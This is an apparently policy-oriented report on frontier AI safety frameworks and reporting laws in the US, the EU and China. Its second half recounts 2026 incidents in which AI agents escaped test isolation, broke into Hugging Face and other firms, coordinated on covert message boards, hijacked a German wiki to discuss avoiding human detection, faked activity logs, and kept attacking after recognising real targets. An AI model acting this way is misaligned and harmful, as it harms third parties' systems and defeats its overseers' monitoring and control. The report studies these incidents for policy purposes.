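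Some evidence suggests that the European Code of Practice widened what the frameworks cover. According to a comparison by METR, the Code requires companies to manage the risk of harmful manipulation, but SB 53 doesn't. Anthropic added its first risk levels for manipulation to its compliance framework in March 2026, and Google DeepMind has also added manipulation to its framework. The Code is a likely reason for both additions, but they don't show that either company now tests for manipulation more thoroughly.

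Other changes weakened developers' commitments. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying the new schedule was meant "to align with regulatory obligations". The Code requires a review at least once a year, so a legal minimum seems to have given Microsoft a reason to do less. The evidence is unusually direct because Microsoft itself cited regulation.

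xAI's June 2026 revision may be a similar case. The old version said that xAI would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The new one refers instead to "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security, language close to that of the European Code. The old threshold was extremely lenient, but at least an outsider could check it.

### A count of revised promises

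Zhu provides the only before-and-after figures. The study divides each framework into individual commitments, traces them through 12 revisions at seven companies, and records whether each became stronger or weaker. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For 64% of the changes, the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog, didn't mention the change or left out its direction or substance.

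The share of changes that weakened a commitment was 78% before SB 53 took effect and 72% afterwards. The share that companies didn't fully explain rose from 60% to 67%, although SB 53 requires a justification for material changes. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The 75% figure makes the frameworks sound worse than they are, because it leaves out new commitments. The picture changes if additions count as improvements:

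| | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened or added |
|---|---|---|
| Before SB 53 took effect | 113 | 84 |
| After | 117 | 166 |
| After, without Meta | 106 | 96 |

The frameworks grew after the law took effect, but mostly because Meta added 57 commitments in one revision. Counting commitments also treats them all as equally important, so a new promise to keep records could offset a lost promise to pause development. The Future of Life Institute similarly reports that frameworks became fuller as deadlines approached but had "weak teeth".

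Zhu doesn't claim that SB 53 caused any of these changes. The study has no comparison group. Language models did most of the initial coding, and no second person checked Zhu's decisions. No published study appears to isolate the effect of a frontier AI law on how developers behave.

### Accusations that developers broke their own frameworks

A large developer that breaks the framework it published under SB 53 also breaks the law. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of doing this by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as having "High" cyber capability, and the group said the model lacked the protections against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's framework required at that level. OpenAI argued that the framework required those protections only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods.

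The case shows the value of California's approach, because without SB 53 OpenAI would only have had to defend its reputation. But it also shows the approach's weakness, because the dispute depended on how to interpret OpenAI's own wording.

xAI may have broken a simpler rule, the duty to justify material changes. Zhu found no public explanation for any of its revisions, including the one in June 2026, which made 44 material changes by the study's count. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, and SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", so this is a question for a prosecutor rather than an established breach.

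Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company follows its safety framework, as *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out. At the time, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews. But Anthropic has since removed three earlier versions of its compliance framework from its hosting portal, so readers can't check its published list of changes against the old texts. The small number of proven breaches is therefore weak evidence that companies comply.

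### Who signed the European Code

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code of Practice, according to Arab48. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, as UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* reports, although the Commission had said that companies outside the Code would face stricter controls. No Chinese developer was among the original signatories.

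| | Code of Practice | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Added a compliance framework; dropped its promise to pause alone |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published a separate framework for European and Californian rules in May 2026 |
| Google | Signed | Revised its framework in September 2025 and April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Signed | Made its framework reviews less frequent |
| Mistral | Signed | Had published no framework by mid-2026 |
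| xAI | Safety chapter only | Revised its framework three times without explanation |
| Meta | Refused | Added 57 commitments; loosened its rule on releasing high-risk models |

Whether a company signed did not reliably predict what it did next. Meta refused to sign but expanded its framework more than any other company in Zhu's study, while Mistral signed and published nothing. Meta's revision also loosened its release rule. Previously, Meta would not release a model that reached the "high" risk level, but it now allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

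The table can't show whether European law works, because the AI Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the Code. It also can't isolate the Code's effect, because companies that already met most of its terms had less reason to refuse to sign.

*New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, connects the Code to Anthropic's decision to give only selected partners access to Mythos. The Code's guidance suggests releasing risky models in stages. But Anthropic would probably have restricted the model without the Code, since it did so everywhere, not just in Europe, and said it wanted to prevent misuse and give defenders time to prepare.

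### Why Mistral scores so badly

Mistral is based in the jurisdiction with the strictest frontier rules, yet it came last in the AI Safety Index. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told AFP that he had expected the company to do more. The ranking has several possible explanations other than a failure of the European rules, so it is weaker evidence against them than it looks.

One possible explanation is that enforcement started too late. The Commission couldn't enforce the duties until August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and evidence collection for the index had ended by then. Models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 also have a longer transition period. Mistral therefore risked no European fine during the period the reviewers examined. However, late enforcement can't be the whole explanation,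 because American signatories of the Code published frameworks under the same timetable.

Another possibility is that Mistral's models were too small for the strictest duties, which normally apply above 10²⁵ training operations, but that may be changing. On 29 October 2026, Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* reported the release of Large 4, Mistral's biggest model so far. It has a trillion parameters but uses 49 billion of them at a time. By the usual estimate, it would cross the threshold if Mistral trained it on more than about 34 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a model of this kind. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk from the duties.

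Mistral may also have done more than it disclosed, since the Code requires little publication. Mistral says that it complies with the AI Act and that the index penalises open-weight models, according to AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. But AFP notes that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which ranked higher, also publish many open-weight models. Mistral also ignored the institute's questionnaire, which would have been an easy way to correct the record. The Seoul commitments specifically required a public framework, so undisclosed work would not satisfy them.

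The remaining explanation is that European law has little effect on practice. Mistral's grade can't confirm this, because Anthropic and OpenAI are subject to the same European rules and may be subject to California's law as well. Mistral's last place shows that a European headquarters doesn't make a developer careful, but it is weak evidence of what would have happened without the AI Act.

Model size and limited disclosure probably explain most of the low grade. Large 4 will be a better test. If it falls under the strictest duties and Mistral still has no adequate framework, that will be much stronger evidence that the law has only a weak effect on what developers do, especially now that the Commission can demand the documents.

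### Products withdrawn in China

China's rules on companion chatbots, which took effect in July 2026, had a much more visible effect. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised humanlike agents as the rules approached. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at New America, visited China that summer and found that many technology companies were worried about complying and that some had removed their AI agents from app stores as a precaution.

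The inference is fairly strong because the withdrawals came close to the deadline, affected the type of product the rules cover, and matched what companies told Sacks privately. A careful comparison would still need to check whether similar products stayed available in countries without such rules, and whether some of the Chinese products were so unpopular that their owners would have closed them anyway.

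The withdrawals also show that a company may respond to a safety rule by leaving the market instead of making its product safer. That protects users, but those who benefited from the product lose it. Still, a binding rule led large companies to withdraw products, whereas the voluntary promise made in Seoul produced no Chinese frameworks. If Beijing made tests for dangerous capabilities a condition of launch, developers would probably run them.

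### How one market's rules reach others

A strict law can change practice in countries that never passed it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" when the rules come from the European Union. The political scientist David Vogel had earlier used the term "California effect" to describe how that state's car-emission standards spread. Such effects occur when companies want to stay in a large market and find it cheaper to follow its rules everywhere than to make separate versions of their products.

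Precautions that a developer takes to satisfy European rules can also make its models safer elsewhere. A developer that leaves dangerous biology out of its training data to comply with those rules will normally sell the same model in Texas, because training a second one could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Better security also helps outside Europe, since a thief who steals the weights from one data centre can use them anywhere. A developer that runs a test for the AI Office can use the result in its other markets. The additions on manipulation are a small example, because they appear in documents that American companies use well beyond Europe.

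Weak standards can spread the same way. Microsoft's longer review interval applies to its whole framework, so a European minimum appears to have lowered a voluntary standard worldwide.

Developers can release a product in some markets and not others, and they have often done so in response to European privacy law. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but delayed it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data-protection regulator raised concerns. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its multimodal Llama models from the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Neither case shows that a law on catastrophic risk delayed a release. If a developer responded to such a law only by leaving Europe, Europeans would lose the product while the company continued to train and use the model elsewhere.

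Even a release can be hard to limit to one group of users. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide, although the US order barred only foreigners from using it. Open weights are harder to keep within one market. A European rule that made Mistral or Z.ai add a precaution before publishing weights would therefore protect people everywhere, but a rule that only restricted downloads in Europe would achieve very little.

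## What the incidents of 2026 showed

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each admitted that their AI models had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. These are the four companies with the highest grades in the AI Safety Index. Fairly ordinary precautions failed, and the developers mostly found out about the intrusions weeks or months later. No frontier AI law clearly required them to report most of them.

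### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and relied on isolating the agents from the internet. The agents got around the isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets.

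Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On 16 July, it disclosed that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

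OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice what its agents were doing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but Axios reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team's repair incidentally erased the message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had built a new board, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

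The isolation failed because of a software flaw, and OpenAI can be partly excused because nobody there knew about it. The failure to pass on warnings is harder to excuse. The managers who handled the July outage didn't know what the other team had seen in May, so they treated a loss of containment as a routine security problem.

The design of the test also contributed. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. OpenAI found that an earlier training run had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by forbidden means. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. Someone reading that reasoning in real time could have stopped the attack, but OpenAI wasn't monitoring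 the model.

Most of this comes from OpenAI. It asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to investigate, but restricted what they could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period they covered as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives it as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the warning in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. OpenAI had little reason to invent embarrassing failures, but it may have left some out.

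### Tests with an open internet connection

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest case was in April. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

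Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Anthropic says that checking every connection beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Leaving a connection open is a more basic mistake than missing an unknown software flaw, so on containment alone Anthropic's failure looks worse than OpenAI's, although Anthropic's models did not deliberately try to escape.

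The three Claude models involved behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned itself into believing again that it was in a simulation. It went on to publish a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The third model, which was unreleased, stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging because the model that stopped was also the newest, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend.

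Meta confirmed a similar case in August, in which a configuration error had again given a model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Fortune (2026) credits the news site The Information with the first report, so Meta may have disclosed it only because journalists already had the story.

Google took longest to go public. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, and Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Google had notified the authorities and the three companies, but it is unclear when. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google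 said it didn't need to announce the intrusions because its safety checks had worked as intended. Gemini did stop each time, but only after entering a real company's systems.

OpenAI's public statement may have brought all of these cases to light. It prompted Anthropic's review, and on 27 July Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Irregular then probably warned its other clients. If OpenAI had sent a confidential report to a regulator instead, Anthropic would have had no reason to start looking that week.

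### Agents on a German wiki

Sometime in May and June, OpenAI agents took over a little-used German website about programming and used it to exchange messages. They were supposed to be able to read the site but not change it. According to *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026), the agents made more than 18,000 posts, some about getting around restrictions and avoiding detection by humans.

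The Nightingale Collective, a research group, revealed the case around the start of September. OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks, but it is unclear how they found out. The company confirmed the incident on 5 September. It had treated the episode as misalignment but the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Security teams have an established routine for telling victims and the public about a breach, but OpenAI said no clear standard existed for reporting misalignment.

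The table shows who knew what, and when.

| | When it happened | Developer knew | Victim told | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Warning signs from late May; link made on 20 July | Found it first; OpenAI made contact by 21 July | By late July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, except one it couldn't reach | Unclear | 30 July |
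| Meta | Unclear | Probably late July | Unclear | Unclear | Early August |
| Google | May | Late July | Date unclear | Date unclear | 18 September |
| OpenAI, German wiki | May–June | Weeks before September | Unclear | By 7 September | Early September, by outsiders |

The list isn't complete. Anthropic, for example, later reported a fourth intrusion.

### Whether any law required a report

California's SB 53 was the only American frontier law in force. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's emergency office said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local writes that the law didn't cover the Anthropic, Meta and German wiki cases either.

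The Hugging Face case is less clear-cut than the official suggested. Because it caused no injuries or catastrophic damage, it could count only under SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found every part of that clause uncertain in July. They were unsure, among other things, whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR reported 16 days after the hearing that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

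KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This seems to overstate the exclusion, which covers only tests designed to provoke deception, because OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. The incident would still have to meet the law's requirement of a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest part to satisfy.

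A more basic problem, they add, is that a company has to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it knows if it must report, although reports are meant to help answer those questions. They would require companies to report unexpected or dangerous behaviour even when nobody is hurt, including behaviour by unreleased models. A company could send a short notice first and the details once it had dealt with the problem. The requirement would produce more reports of minor events, but a short notice takes little work.

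Even if SB 53 had applied, the state would have learned little from a report with a date and a brief summary, whereas OpenAI's voluntary report ran to 37 pages. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. He has an interest in saying so, but SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits. OpenAI opposed that bill and now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

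Older laws may still have consequences. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the breach, and California's has announced an investigation in addition to the FTC's. But ordinary data-breach laws require the hacked organisation to disclose the breach. They couldn't have revealed Anthropic's incidents, because the victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed them.

Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* cites the EU AI Act's exemption for testing before release in this case. The exemption may cover the model mainly responsible for the breach, since OpenAI never released it. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released that model broadly two days before the intrusion began, so OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the exemption covers the whole incident.

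OpenAI sent the European Commission a report on the German wiki, but a spokesperson wouldn't say when it arrived, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. The date matters because the AI Act requires reports "without undue delay". The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the fixed deadlines in the Code of Practice apply only if an incident involves a security breach or serious harm, and nobody has shown that the wiki takeover involved either. A developer could therefore decide that it has no fixed deadline for reporting 18,000 unauthorised posts by its agents.

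### How much the deadlines would have mattered

The AI Act's own deadlines of two, ten and 15 days, which Freshfields describes, apply to high-risk uses such as hiring. Only the voluntary Code sets fixed deadlines for frontier developers. In the last column of the table, time runs from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, as if each rule had applied.

| | Who must report | Deadline | Report due |
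|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The frontier developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 4 August |
| European Code of Practice | The developer of the model | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July |
| Chinese cybersecurity rules | The operator of the affected network | Four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure | 20 July |

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, well within the Californian and European deadlines. China's rules set much shorter deadlines, but on a plain reading they would have required Hugging Face, whose servers were attacked, to report the attack. A Chinese developer in OpenAI's position would probably have had to report the damage to its own network within hours, but not necessarily what its agents had done to another company's network.

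Shorter reporting deadlines would have made little difference in these cases, because a deadline starts only when somebody notices the incident. Anthropic's earliest intrusion went undiscovered for about three months, but the company informed two of the victims within four days of starting its review. A duty to check test logs regularly would have saved far more time than cutting a 15-day limit to three days. The German wiki case is the exception, because OpenAI knew about it for weeks. A clear definition with a firm deadline could have led to earlier disclosure.

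### Why the known cases are American

All the developers in the first table are American, but this does not show that Chinese or European developers contain their agents better.

American agents may simply be more capable. This could explain the Hugging Face breach, in which agents found and combined several unknown software flaws, but it explains the other incidents less well. Anthropic says its models used basic techniques, and the first intrusion was in April. The best Chinese models were only months behind at hacking, so by the summer they could probably have done much the same if someone had accidentally left them online with instructions to attack.

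The American companies also ran more of the tests in which such accidents happen. Anthropic, Meta and Google all had trouble with test environments from Irregular, so their cases are closer to one mistake by a shared supplier than to three independent failures. Z.ai's lack of outside testing before release is a weakness in its precautions, but it would have protected the company from this kind of accident, which can only happen to developers that commission outside hacking tests.

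Disclosure matters at least as much. In July, KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers hadn't disclosed any similar incidents, and warned that this didn't mean there had been none. Within two months, Meta and Google had both confirmed intrusions. Google's had happened before KQED's warning, so at least Google's silence had been misleading.

A victim would probably notice an attack as large as the one on Hugging Face, so the lack of any public report is weak evidence against one, though the victim might not be able to tell whose agents were responsible. For small intrusions, a lack of reports is almost no evidence unless the developer has looked. Anthropic found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, only because it searched for them. If DeepSeek or Mistral published a similar review and found nothing, that would be real evidence of good containment.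 A report to a Chinese regulator would not help outsiders unless the regulator published it.

The incidents count against the American companies' grades. Anthropic and OpenAI did best in an index that relies heavily on published documents, but their documents didn't stop either company from testing dangerous agents in an environment it wasn't monitoring closely enough. A lower-graded developer might have done worse, but nobody has enough evidence to tell.

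### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for their governments to report AI incidents to each other. They planned the next round of talks on AI safety for November. Lee and Hedlin, writing in Delo, call the channel the most concrete result of the September meeting.

The best argument for it is that an accident can look like an attack. Suppose an agent belonging to Larch, the invented American developer, escapes from a test and breaks into a bank in Shanghai. Chinese investigators would find stolen credentials and traffic from American servers. An AI and national-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done what OpenAI's agents did, Americans would likely call it cyber-espionage and respond with indictments or sanctions. A quick message from Washington could prevent a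 similar reaction in Beijing. China might doubt the message, because a government that had ordered an attack could also claim it was an accident. Logs or an independent investigation would make the explanation more credible.

Lee and Hedlin's main objection is that governments can't pass on information they don't have. No federal law requires American developers to report safety incidents, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord commits its signatories to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadline and doesn't require them to tell a regulator. In the example, Larch could discover the break-in on Monday and legally keep it from the federal government for months. Google told the authorities about its intrusions, but the channel would depend on every developer choosing to do the same.

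China's government has more power to demand information, but many of the country's best experts work outside the agencies that hold this power. Lee and Hedlin want the CAC to set reporting rules and want technical bodies to develop the tests. For the United States, they propose auditors with a duty to report and compulsory testing of the most advanced models.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September agreement, finds the same gap between expertise and authority in both governments. It cites as a precedent the AI talks that American and Chinese officials began in Geneva in May 2024, which did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society mainly blames the choice of participants, who were generalist diplomats and security officials without technical capacity or authority over frontier models.

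Sharing incident reports also carries a risk. A useful report on the Hugging Face breach would describe what the agents could do, which might encourage a rival to build similar ones. Sheehan similarly points out that explaining how to test for a dangerous capability can come close to explaining how to create it. He suggests sharing methods that improve safety much more than capability. By the same principle, an incident report could include which system was affected, that the attack was an accident and whether it had stopped, but leave out how the agents got in. Washington could have sent that much about Hugging Face on 21 July, because OpenAI had just published it, but it would have needed Google to come forward before sending anything about the intrusions in May.
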